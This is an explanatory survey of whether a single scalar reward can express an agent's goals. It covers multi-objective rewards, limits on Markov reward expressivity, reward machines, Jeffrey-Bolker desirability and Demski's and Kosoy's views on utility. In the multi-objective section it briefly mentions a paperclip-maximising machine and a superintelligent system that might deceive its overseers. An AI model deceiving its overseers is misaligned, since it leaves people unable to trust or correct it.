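In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published the paper "Reward is Enough". AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Sutton, describes the paper's hypothesis as the claim that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help.

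Silver and his co-authors treated reward as a single number at each time step. They acknowledged that agents can have several objectives, but held that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They thought that methods for multiple objectives solve special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that this gets the relation backwards, because a single reward is a vector with one component. They add that weighted sums have the blind spot described above and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order.

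Their practical argument is that adding the values discards information. With equal weights, the nurse's three plans are worth 5, 5 and 4. If she later comes to care more about rest, she can't tell from these numbers which plan to switch to, but she can from the original vectors. An agent that learns how each policy does on every value can adapt at once when its priorities change. A defender of the single number could let the agent observe the current weights and train it on many different ones, but would then be conceding that the separate values are worth tracking.

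Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have to eat, drink and avoid pain, and these needs operate on different timescales. Some brain regions may represent these needs on a common scale, but the weight of each need changes with the animal's condition. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* observes that having many drives does not by itself refute the view that one reward is enough, since the state on which the reward depends can include the animal's condition. A single reward can then be higher for food when the animal is hungry.

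Edmonds identifies a problem with this move in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*. If we may adjust the exchange rate in every new context to fit what the agent does, the single utility function explains no more than the twitching robot's did. He gives the example of a chess player who watches several indicators, such as the number of pieces, control of the centre and time on the clock, and trades them off differently in different positions, perhaps even in the same position on another day. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off is a result of deciding rather than the motive behind it. Chess may not be the best example, because the chance of winning gives a common measure for all the indicators, even if the player can't calculate it. His other example, an agent who wants both income and love, has no such measure.

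Vamplew and colleagues also argue for separate objectives on safety grounds. They compare the pebble collector to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. An agent with separate objectives, they argue, could explain which trade-off it made and defer to people when it meets an unfamiliar one. For example, a factory system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production might try to shut down safely when a parrot gets loose. These are good reasons to keep objectives visible, but they don't show that a vector is safe. People can leave an important value out of a vector as easily as out of a sum, and Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers.

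Later work has made the disagreement more precise. Bowling and colleagues proved that, on their interpretation of the reward hypothesis, a single reward that depends only on the latest event is enough exactly when the agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about time. They also cite Shuwa Miura's proof that vectors of such rewards can express more goals than single rewards can, but note that the additional goals violate at least one axiom. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived the conditions under which a single reward of this kind can express a task with several objectives, and found that it cannot express most such tasks. Part of the difficulty comes from adding reward over time rather than from adding values together.

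These results don't settle whether the axioms are reasonable, because someone who accepts them can say that a rational agent shouldn't have the additional goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask only that researchers recognise what they give up when they write down a reward, such as the possibility that happiness and justice are incomparable, and that they be open to other ways of describing goals.

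Some researchers now keep the values separate. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends reasoning about the whole Pareto front when safety, fairness and efficiency conflict. The standard method merges people's judgements into one reward, but *LEMUR* (2026) learns a separate reward model from each stream of human feedback and trains a set of policies that make different trade-offs. Someone still has to choose one of these policies, but they can see what each would sacrifice before deciding how much each value matters.

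## Which goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards over time?

Even an agent with only one value has to combine what happens at different times. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to do this is also to add. At each time step the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action, and the utility of the trajectory is the sum of the rewards along the way:

U(trajectory) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

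Here s₁ is the state at the first step, a₁ is the action the agent takes then, and T is the last step. If the process has no fixed end, rewards usually count for less the later they come. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later. R depends only on the current state and action, so the same action in the same state earns the same reward whatever happened before. Researchers call these Markov rewards. Kahneman's measure of experienced utility, which adds up pleasure moment by moment, has a similar structure.

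### Keeping a promise

Suppose a woman can promise on Monday to visit a sick friend, and on Friday she either visits him or stays at home. She wants to keep her promise if she has made one, and otherwise she would rather stay at home. The state records only what day it is. Let p and n be the rewards for promising and not promising on Monday, and v and h the rewards for visiting and staying at home on Friday. Her preferences require

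p + v > p + h, and n + h > n + v.

The first inequality implies that v is greater than h, and the second implies the opposite, so no rewards fit her preferences. A utility function over whole trajectories can fit them by assigning 1 to promising and visiting, 1 to not promising and staying at home, and 0 to everything else. The difficulty therefore comes from adding up rewards, not from using numbers.

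Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the desire to keep a promise and the value of narrative coherence as examples of what reward functions cannot easily express unless the state contains all the relevant history. Someone who cares about how the parts of her life fit together cannot judge one year of it without knowing about the others.

### Turning the same way in two rooms

A robot patrols two rooms, A and B, and turns either left or right in each. We want it to turn the same way in both, and we don't mind which way. Suppose that turning does not affect which room comes next, so the robot visits room A m times and room B n times whatever it does. (If we discount later rewards, m and n are discounted counts.)

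| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left in A, left in B | Yes | m · R(A, left) + n · R(B, left) |
| Right in A, right in B | Yes | m · R(A, right) + n · R(B, right) |
| Left in A, right in B | No | m · R(A, left) + n · R(B, right) |
| Right in A, left in B | No | m · R(A, right) + n · R(B, left) |

Adding the totals of the two acceptable policies gives the same four terms as adding the totals of the two unacceptable ones, so the two sums are equal. If each acceptable policy had a higher total than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. Therefore, no reward function gives both acceptable policies higher totals than both unacceptable ones.

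Whether a goal can be written as a sum of rewards depends on which policies we accept. If we accept every policy except turning right in both rooms, we can give a reward of 1 for each left turn and 0 for each right turn. With one visit to each room, the acceptable policies then score 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one scores 0. But if we also want the three acceptable policies to be equally good, no rewards will work, because any rewards that give those three the same total also give it to the unacceptable policy.

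*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a task with the same structure still can't be written as a sum of rewards even if the robot's actions affect where it goes next. We can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the robot's action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the total reward. The two acceptable policies differ in both rooms, so changing one into the other this way takes us through an unacceptable policy that is at least as good as the acceptable one we started with.

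### Three kinds of task, and a test

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing rewards. They consider three forms that Alice's task might take:

- A set of acceptable policies, as in the example of the two rooms.
- A ranking of policies, which may be partial. Alice might regard some policies as great, some as good and some as unacceptable, and have no view about the rest.
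- A ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For instance, Bob should safely reach a goal in under thirty steps, or at least reach a subgoal in under twenty.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each form of task, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Another example from the paper is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

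They also provide a test for whether a suitable reward function exists in a given environment. To calculate a policy's expected total reward, one multiplies the reward for each state-action pair by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to produce that pair, then adds up the results. These expected counts don't depend on the rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none do. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single state.

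The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem can be large. With two actions and twenty states, there are more than a million policies to rank. Alice also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues examined how common these failures are by applying the test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is evidence that failures also occur outside specially constructed cases. However, the tasks people want done probably have more structure than a random set of policies, so we can't infer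 from these results how often a designer will meet the problem.

If Alice needs only one policy, and it always chooses the same action in the same state, some Markov reward function makes it optimal, as Skalse and Abate confirm. She can give 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, as we did for the twitching robot. But she must already know the right behaviour to do this. Skalse and Abate also point out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the rewards should rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

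### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling and colleagues proved that Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when an agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom about time. These preferences are between lotteries whose prizes are histories, which are sequences of what the agent observes and does.

They call the fifth axiom Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with the event t added at the start of every history in it. The axiom requires that each event t have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for any lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between

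- a gamble that gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and
- a gamble that gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise.

If γ(t) is 1, these are even gambles. The agent will get t followed by one of the two lotteries, or the other lottery without t, and must not care which lottery t precedes. In terms of utilities, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

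So an earlier event may reduce or remove the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse it. If we give the empty history a utility of 0 and put it in place of B, we get

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A),

where r(t) is the utility of t on its own. Applying this equation to each event in turn makes the utility of a history into a sum of discounted rewards. The discount may differ from one event to another, which is more flexible than the single discount factor that most algorithms use.

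The earlier examples violate Memorylessness, the condition that Shakerinava and colleagues used for lexicographic rewards, because the ranking of later options depends on the past. A left turn in room B is better than a right turn if the agent turned left in room A, but worse if it turned right there. Similarly, a promise on Monday reverses the ranking of Friday's options. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the other four axioms, an agent satisfies Memorylessness exactly when it satisfies a version of their axiom in which γ(t) may exceed 1. Memorylessness is much less plausible than Transitivity as a general requirement of rationality, because it would make it irrational to care about keeping promises for their own sake.

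Attitudes to risk provide another example. Suppose a trader's utility is the square root of her total earnings, so she satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. She can take $4 for certain or an even chance of $10 or nothing. If she has earned nothing so far, the certain $4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.58, so she takes the $4. If she has already earned $100, the expected utilities are about 10.20 and 10.24, so she gambles. Her choice depends on her past earnings, so the state must include them.

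Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the totals they assign differ only in their zero and unit. So if rewards measure what the trader earns, no other Markov reward function can assign each of her trajectories the square root of its original total. This may be possible in a particular environment where many of these trajectories can't occur, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail.

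### Being able to return

Some goals concern what an agent could do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to its starting point. A robot violates this instruction if it enters a room whose door locks behind it, even if it never tries to leave.

In a building we know well, we can list the rooms that lock and give a negative reward for entering them. But other rooms may lock in the next building, so the same rewards would be wrong there. Skalse and Abate prove that a modal task always has an equivalent Markov reward function in any one environment, but that no single reward function works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. They argue that making the list by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to pursue a task in an unfamiliar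 environment. They also think modal instructions could be safer. If a robot has trained in an imperfect simulation, it may be better to keep it away from states that could easily lead to an accident than to penalise only accidents.

### Formulas and machines

There are other ways to state goals about time. Linear temporal logic adds a few operators, such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", to the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if". We can express the aim of keeping promises as

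always (if she makes a promise, then eventually she visits).

A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and we rank policies by the probability that the formula is true. The logic describes only what happens on a single trajectory, so it can't express the instruction to remain able to return. Logics that also describe alternative futures can express many such instructions.

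A reward machine instead combines rewards with a small, explicit memory. It has a finite number of internal states, rules for moving between them, and a reward function for each move. The promise needs two internal states:

| Internal state | What she does | Next internal state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise outstanding | Promises to visit | Promise outstanding | 0 |
| No promise outstanding | Anything else | No promise outstanding | 0 |
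| Promise outstanding | Visits | No promise outstanding | 0 |
| Promise outstanding | Anything else | Promise outstanding | −1 |

If she promises on Monday to visit and does so on Thursday, she gets a reward of −1 on both Tuesday and Wednesday. The formula is true whether she visits on Tuesday or ten years later, but the machine gives a lower total for a longer delay. She satisfies both perfectly if she never promises anything. We could try to fix this by rewarding her for each promise she keeps, but then she could collect rewards by making pointless promises.

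The machine gives almost the same score to a woman who will never visit and one who certainly will, but probably not for years. The formula distinguishes them. Suppose that after promising on Monday she visits each day with probability q. If q is above 0, however small, she is certain to visit eventually, so the formula is true with probability 1. If q is 0, that probability is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine's expected total is about −8.2 when q is 0.01, −8.9 when q is 0.001, and −9 when q is 0.

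### Comparing the formalisms

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They settled this question for all 289 ordered pairs. The table gives a limitation of five of the formalisms:

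| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted sum | Turning the same way in both rooms is better than turning different ways |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted sum, with a finite memory | A sudden drop in value when a small chance of acting falls to zero |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | A best, a middle and a worst policy when nothing is left to chance |
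| Average reward | Long-run average reward per step | A difference that appears only in the first few steps |
| Any utility function over trajectories | Expected utility | Reaching a goal with a probability of at least 0.5 is enough, and a higher probability is no better |

Temporal logic, reward machines and average rewards can each express some ranking of policies that the other two cannot. A few formalisms can express everything that the less expressive formalisms ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these few is practical to optimise in general. Some results also depend on generous assumptions, such as allowing a separate reward for every possible transition between states. The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state, but an agent with a goal about the past may need to remember the past to pursue that goal.

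Another option is to keep several rewards separate. Shuwa Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that separate rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the acceptable pair in the two-room example.

### Adding the past to the state

Defenders of rewards can reply that these examples only show that we described the state badly. If the state includes whether the woman has promised, we can give a reward of 1 for visiting when she has and for staying at home when she hasn't. If it includes which way the robot last turned, we can give a reward of 1 for turning the same way again. This reply is natural because a person's memory of her promise is part of her present condition.

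For anyone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the reply is also completely general. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can define the reward for an event t after a history h as the amount it adds to utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If each reward is the change in utility at that step, the intermediate utilities cancel when we add the rewards along a history. The sum is the utility of the whole history, provided that the empty history has a utility of 0. So any utility function over finite histories can be written as a sum of rewards, as long as each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

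The main drawback of including the whole past in the state is the memory it requires. An agent with two actions has more than a billion possible sequences of actions after thirty steps. If each counts as a different state, the agent never returns to an earlier state and cannot directly reuse what it learned there. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources may be unable to compute rewards that depend on the whole past. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), rewards became popular largely for reasons that have little to do with how many goals they can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on this method. Dynamic programming still works with a larger state, but becomes impractical if the state has to contain the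 whole past.

Most goals require remembering only part of the past. The robot needs to remember one turn, and the woman needs to remember whether she has a promise to keep. A reward machine is a systematic way to add only the memory required. If we treat its internal state as part of the environment's state, its rewards are ordinary Markov rewards, so a defender can fairly describe it as a larger state. But someone has to work out what the machine should record. If it records promises but not releases from them, the woman will still visit a friend who has told her not to come.

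Someone other than the agent can hold the memory. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and supplies the rewards. Alice could remember Bob's promises and reward him accordingly. But if Bob keeps no record of them, the same visit will earn a reward on some Fridays and not on others, and he won't be able to tell which.

Adding history can also change what a reward measures. Abel and colleagues observe that several disciplines use reward as a stand-in for the immediate worth of a situation, such as the cost of buying a solar panel. But a reward on Friday for visiting because of Monday's promise need not measure how good Friday is for anyone. It may just record the value of a pattern that extends over the week. This matters if we want to use the woman's rewards to measure how well each day went for her, but not if we only want her to keep her promise.

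Remembering more of the past doesn't help with every goal in this section. A robot that remembers every room it has entered may still not know whether the next door will lock behind it, so its state would also have to include a map of the building. If an agent wants to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care about doing better, no amount of memory is enough, because its preferences violate Independence and so don't correspond to the expected value of any utility function over histories.

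## Must an evaluation apply to complete descriptions of the world?

Defenders of rewards can meet many objections by adding to the state: a record of promises, the robot's last turn, a map of the building. If we keep adding whatever an agent might care about, we end up with a complete description of the world, and the agent's utility function has to assign a number to each such description. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls one version of this view "reductive utility". It has three parts:

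- A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle, and the agent's beliefs are about which world is the actual one.
- A utility function U from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
- U is computable, which means that some program can take a description of any world and a margin of error, print a number within that margin of U, and stop.

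This view is attractive partly because, unlike ordinary rewards, it lets an agent care about things it will never observe, such as how a friend fares after they lose touch. It also implies that the physical facts determine how good a world is, so if the agent cares about beauty, U must include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of particles. And it seems natural to require that U be computable, because the agent has to calculate with it.

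Demski acknowledges that he might be attacking a straw man, though he says another researcher told him something similar. He later added that he had made the view more extreme than necessary. Someone could keep its first two parts and give up computability.

### When the picture of physics changes

A woman in 1790 who wants her children's bedroom to be warm might believe, like many scientists of her day, that heat is a fluid called caloric. If her utility function applies to complete physical descriptions of the world, it applies to distributions of caloric. Suppose she then learns that caloric doesn't exist and that heat is the motion of particles. None of the worlds she had assigned a number to now seems possible, so she can no longer use her utility function to decide what to aim for, even though she would still want a warm bedroom.

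Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher who reviewed Demski's essay, calls this the "ontological crisis" problem and agrees that it is real. A defender of utility could say that the woman's utility function was always about bedrooms and temperatures, and that she only learned from physics how to heat a room. This is a sensible reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the idea that utility applies to complete physical descriptions, and must still explain how the woman's everyday concepts connect to each new theory of physics.

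### A button that can wait

Demski's argument against computability uses a puzzle called the procrastination paradox. You may press a button on any day. You get 10 if you ever press it, no matter how late, and lose 10 if you never do. We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. For example, 0001000… is the world in which you press it on the fourth day.

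No program can compute this utility function, even to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, such a program would have to print a number close to −10 and stop after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Given a string that starts with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the correct answer is 10.

More generally, a computable utility function must be continuous, which means that if two worlds agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. The temporal logic formula for keeping promises isn't continuous either, because however long a woman has put off a promised visit, she might still make it tomorrow.

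A defender of reductive utility can welcome this result because it rules out a troublesome kind of preference. The problem doesn't arise for someone who minds delay. If pressing the button on day t is worth 20 · 0.99ᵗ − 10, the utility falls gradually towards −10 and a program can compute it. But pressing the button after a hundred days is then worth only about −2.7. That utility doesn't describe someone who wants an old debt repaid eventually and doesn't mind when. It seems odd to call her preference illegitimate because a program can't compute its utility from an infinite string.

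### Desirabilities of propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does not require the agent to evaluate worlds. One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that how much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get cramp. How bad a swim with cramp would be depends in turn on how likely you are to drown. It is therefore hard to find outcomes, other than complete worlds, whose value does not depend on beliefs.

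Jeffrey instead assigns both a probability P and a desirability U to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = (P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose a woman has applied for jobs in Lisbon and in her home town, and can get at most one of them. She gives getting the Lisbon job a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of 10, and getting the job at home a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 0. If she learns only that she has got one of the two jobs, the desirability of this news is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.5 = 4.

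The theory assigns desirabilities to propositions and doesn't require complete worlds. If there were such worlds and they had utilities, the desirability of a proposition would be the expected utility given that the proposition is true. But the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the theory's axioms, assumed that one can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so no proposition describes a world completely. The Lisbon job, for example, might come with a pleasant manager or an unpleasant one, and each of these possibilities can be divided further, without end.

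Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gives a theorem that derives both sets of numbers from preferences between propositions. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous in a suitable sense, and must satisfy two further axioms:

- Averaging. If A and B cannot both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
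- Impartiality. Suppose no two of A, B and C can be true together, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must remain so when we replace C with any other proposition that is incompatible with A and B.

Impartiality works as a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 10, while C has a desirability of 0 and a probability of 0.3. If A has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" has a desirability of 4. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of 5. These two desirabilities are equal only if A and B are equally probable, and the choice of C shouldn't affect the result of the test.

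Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain this axiom only by using the averaging formula it is supposed to help prove, though he thinks one of Savage's axioms has the same fault. The theory needs the axiom because, as Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Averaging and continuity alone allow some preferences that can't be represented by a probability and a desirability.

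Averaging resembles Independence but requires much less. Independence covers mixtures of two options in any proportion, whereas Jeffrey's theory uses only the probabilities that the agent actually gives to propositions. The agent therefore never has to consider gambles she believes to be impossible, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this as a major advantage over Savage's theory, which requires preferences between impossible acts. Jeffrey's propositions can also be about the agent herself, including what she will choose, so the theory suits an agent who regards herself as part of the world.

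### How far preferences fix the numbers

Avoiding impossible gambles comes at a price, because the agent's preferences then reveal less about her. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, only the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. In Bolker's, if P and U represent the agent's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · U(A) + d) and U′(A) = (a · U(A) + b) / (c · U(A) + d),

provided that ad − bc is positive, c · U(A) + d is positive for every proposition A, and the new probabilities still add up to 1.

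Suppose the woman also gives a desirability of −4 to getting no job, which has a probability of 0.5. Taking a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 1 gives a second description of her:

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.2 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Home | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No job | 0.5 | −4 | 0.4 | −7.5 |
| Lisbon or home | 0.5 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Lisbon or no job | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
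| Home or no job | 0.8 | −2.5 | 0.7 | −4.3 |

Both descriptions rank the six propositions in the same order, and this remains true if we divide the propositions further, as long as nothing has a desirability of −20 or less. But on the first description she thinks the job at home is more likely than the one in Lisbon, and on the second she thinks they are equally likely. We can't work out from her preferences which description is right. A realist about utility will say that there is still a fact about what she believes, and that we need evidence besides her preferences to discover it.

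The exception is when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Then c · U(A) + d can be positive for every proposition only if c is 0, so the probabilities are unique and desirability is as fixed as ordinary utility. Savage's theory excludes unbounded utilities because they would allow gambles of infinite value, like the St. Petersburg ticket. Jeffrey's theory can allow them because it doesn't let us construct a gamble by assigning probabilities of our choice.

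### Good news and good decisions

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory is that it fails to distinguish what an act causes from what it indicates. Broome discusses a game between you and a twin who thinks very much as you do. If you both act nicely, you each get 5, and if you both act nastily, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You each care only about your own payment.

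Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will do the same as you. The desirability of acting nicely is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, while that of acting nastily is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. If you choose the more desirable act, you will be nice. But you can't influence your twin, and you will get more by being nasty whatever she does. Most people who have considered the case think that a self-interested player should be nasty.

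Broome accepts that this may be a serious objection to the theory as an account of decision, but not as an account of valuation. If you learned that you were going to act nicely, you would be right to be pleased, because your twin would probably act nicely too. In this sense it would be better for you to act nicely, even if it would be irrational to choose to. An agent's evaluation of a proposition can therefore differ from its reason to make the proposition true. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that one can combine Jeffrey's propositions with a different rule for choosing, such as one that considers only what an act causes.

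### Estimates without a function

Demski argues that Jeffrey's approach helps with both difficulties for reductive utility. Propositions about bedrooms have the same standing as those about particles, since an agent infers both from experience. The woman in 1790 can keep the desirability she gave to a warm bedroom and add propositions about moving particles as she learns about them. She only has to make sure that the averaging formula still holds between the old and new propositions.

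The agent can also handle the button without ever evaluating an endless string. It needs a probability of ever pressing the button, which it can revise each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ of never pressing the button, ¼ of pressing it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the desirability of its situation is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10. This starts at 0 and falls to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8 over the next three days. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent will press it immediately. Each of these numbers is easy to compute, although the utility function over worlds is not computable.

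Demski goes further than Jeffrey by drawing on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before one can prove or refute them. An agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a Dutch book. The agent estimates utility as it would any other uncertain quantity, and its estimates need not come from an underlying function or ever become final. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

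The approach does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the reward for pressing the button grows by 1 for each day of delay, and the agent is 99% sure that it will press eventually. Waiting is then worth at least 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 10 = 10.79, compared with 10 for pressing now, so it waits. If it remains confident enough, it may wait forever. Demski concedes that an agent based on logical induction could do this, since the theory doesn't guarantee that beliefs about such questions will ever become correct. The agent's belief that it will eventually press the button is coherent every day, although it is false. Demski regards the problem of correcting this behaviour as unsolved.

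### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution to the problem of changing physics. A complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirabilities. It would also need proofs that an agent following these rules will do well. Demski hopes logical induction can provide all this, but Kosoy says Demski has not shown that it does. The objection is strong, because averaging requires only that the desirability of a warm bedroom equal the average over all the ways particles could make it warm. It doesn't determine how the woman should value a particular arrangement she had never thought of.

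She also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. Researchers don't yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones, and she would rather study the simplest interesting case before generalising. And she doesn't think Jeffrey's approach handles the uncomputable cases as easily as Demski suggests. Suppose someone generates a computer program at random by tossing a coin, and a mechanism presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the mechanism ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The calculation for the button was easy only because the agent's beliefs were so simple. An agent could keep improving its estimate by running programs for longer, but it would have no general way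 to tell how close the estimate was.

Finally, Kosoy argues that we can solve the problem of changing physics without giving up utility functions. Her proposal builds on infra-Bayesianism, which she describes in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) as a response to situations where a learner can't assume that its hypotheses include the true environment. Each hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected result within the set. For example, the agent would value a bet on the bent coin by its expected payoff at the least favourable chance of heads.

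In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel apply this theory to agents that are part of the physical world. They argue that giving each theory of physics a translation into the concepts the agent values makes some strange hypotheses too easy to state. Once a hypothesis includes a translation from particles to paperclips, for instance, adding that a constant of nature will double if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would have to take that possibility seriously.

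One proposal is to assign value to the computations that physical processes carry out, rather than to physical states. If an agent wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. Different hypotheses may describe physical states in completely different terms, but they must all determine, at least roughly, which computations the universe is running. The utility function can therefore stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes.

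This solution restricts what an agent can want, because the original theory includes a monotonicity principle under which, roughly, running an additional computation can never make things worse. Yet most people would prefer that some painful experiences never happened. A year after publication, a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) proposes new definitions that remove the restriction. So Kosoy can fairly claim that changing physics doesn't force us to abandon utility functions, but her way of keeping them replaces ordinary expectation and requires a controversial view of what has value.

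### Histories that may end

Descriptions can also be incomplete because a history stops. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter study this possibility using AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers a vast range of programs that might describe its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximises expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace total reward with a more general utility function over histories.

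Some of the programs stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of the next observation may therefore add up to less than 1. Suppose there are two possible observations. The first leads to a utility of 10 and has a probability of 0.5, while the second leads to a utility of 4 and has a probability of 0.3. We can treat the missing 0.2 in several ways:

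| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The history ends, with a utility of 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2 |
| It could belong to either observation, and we assume the worst | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| We ignore it and scale up the other probabilities | 6.2 / 0.8 = 7.75 |

Researchers have often used the first treatment, interpreting the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and think it is equally natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. They calculate expected utility with the Choquet integral. In their setting, this gives the lowest expected utility that any way of distributing the missing probability could produce, as in the second row.

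The interpretation of the missing probability can change what the agent should do. In one example, an agent can repeatedly choose a safe action that gives a reward of 1 or a dangerous one that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the process before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. If the process can end, always choosing the dangerous action is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the agent should choose the safe one. If the missing probability represents ignorance, the process continues and the worst possible reward at each step is 1. Always choosing the dangerous action is then worth 1 + (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3, so the agent should choose it instead. The two interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is zero.

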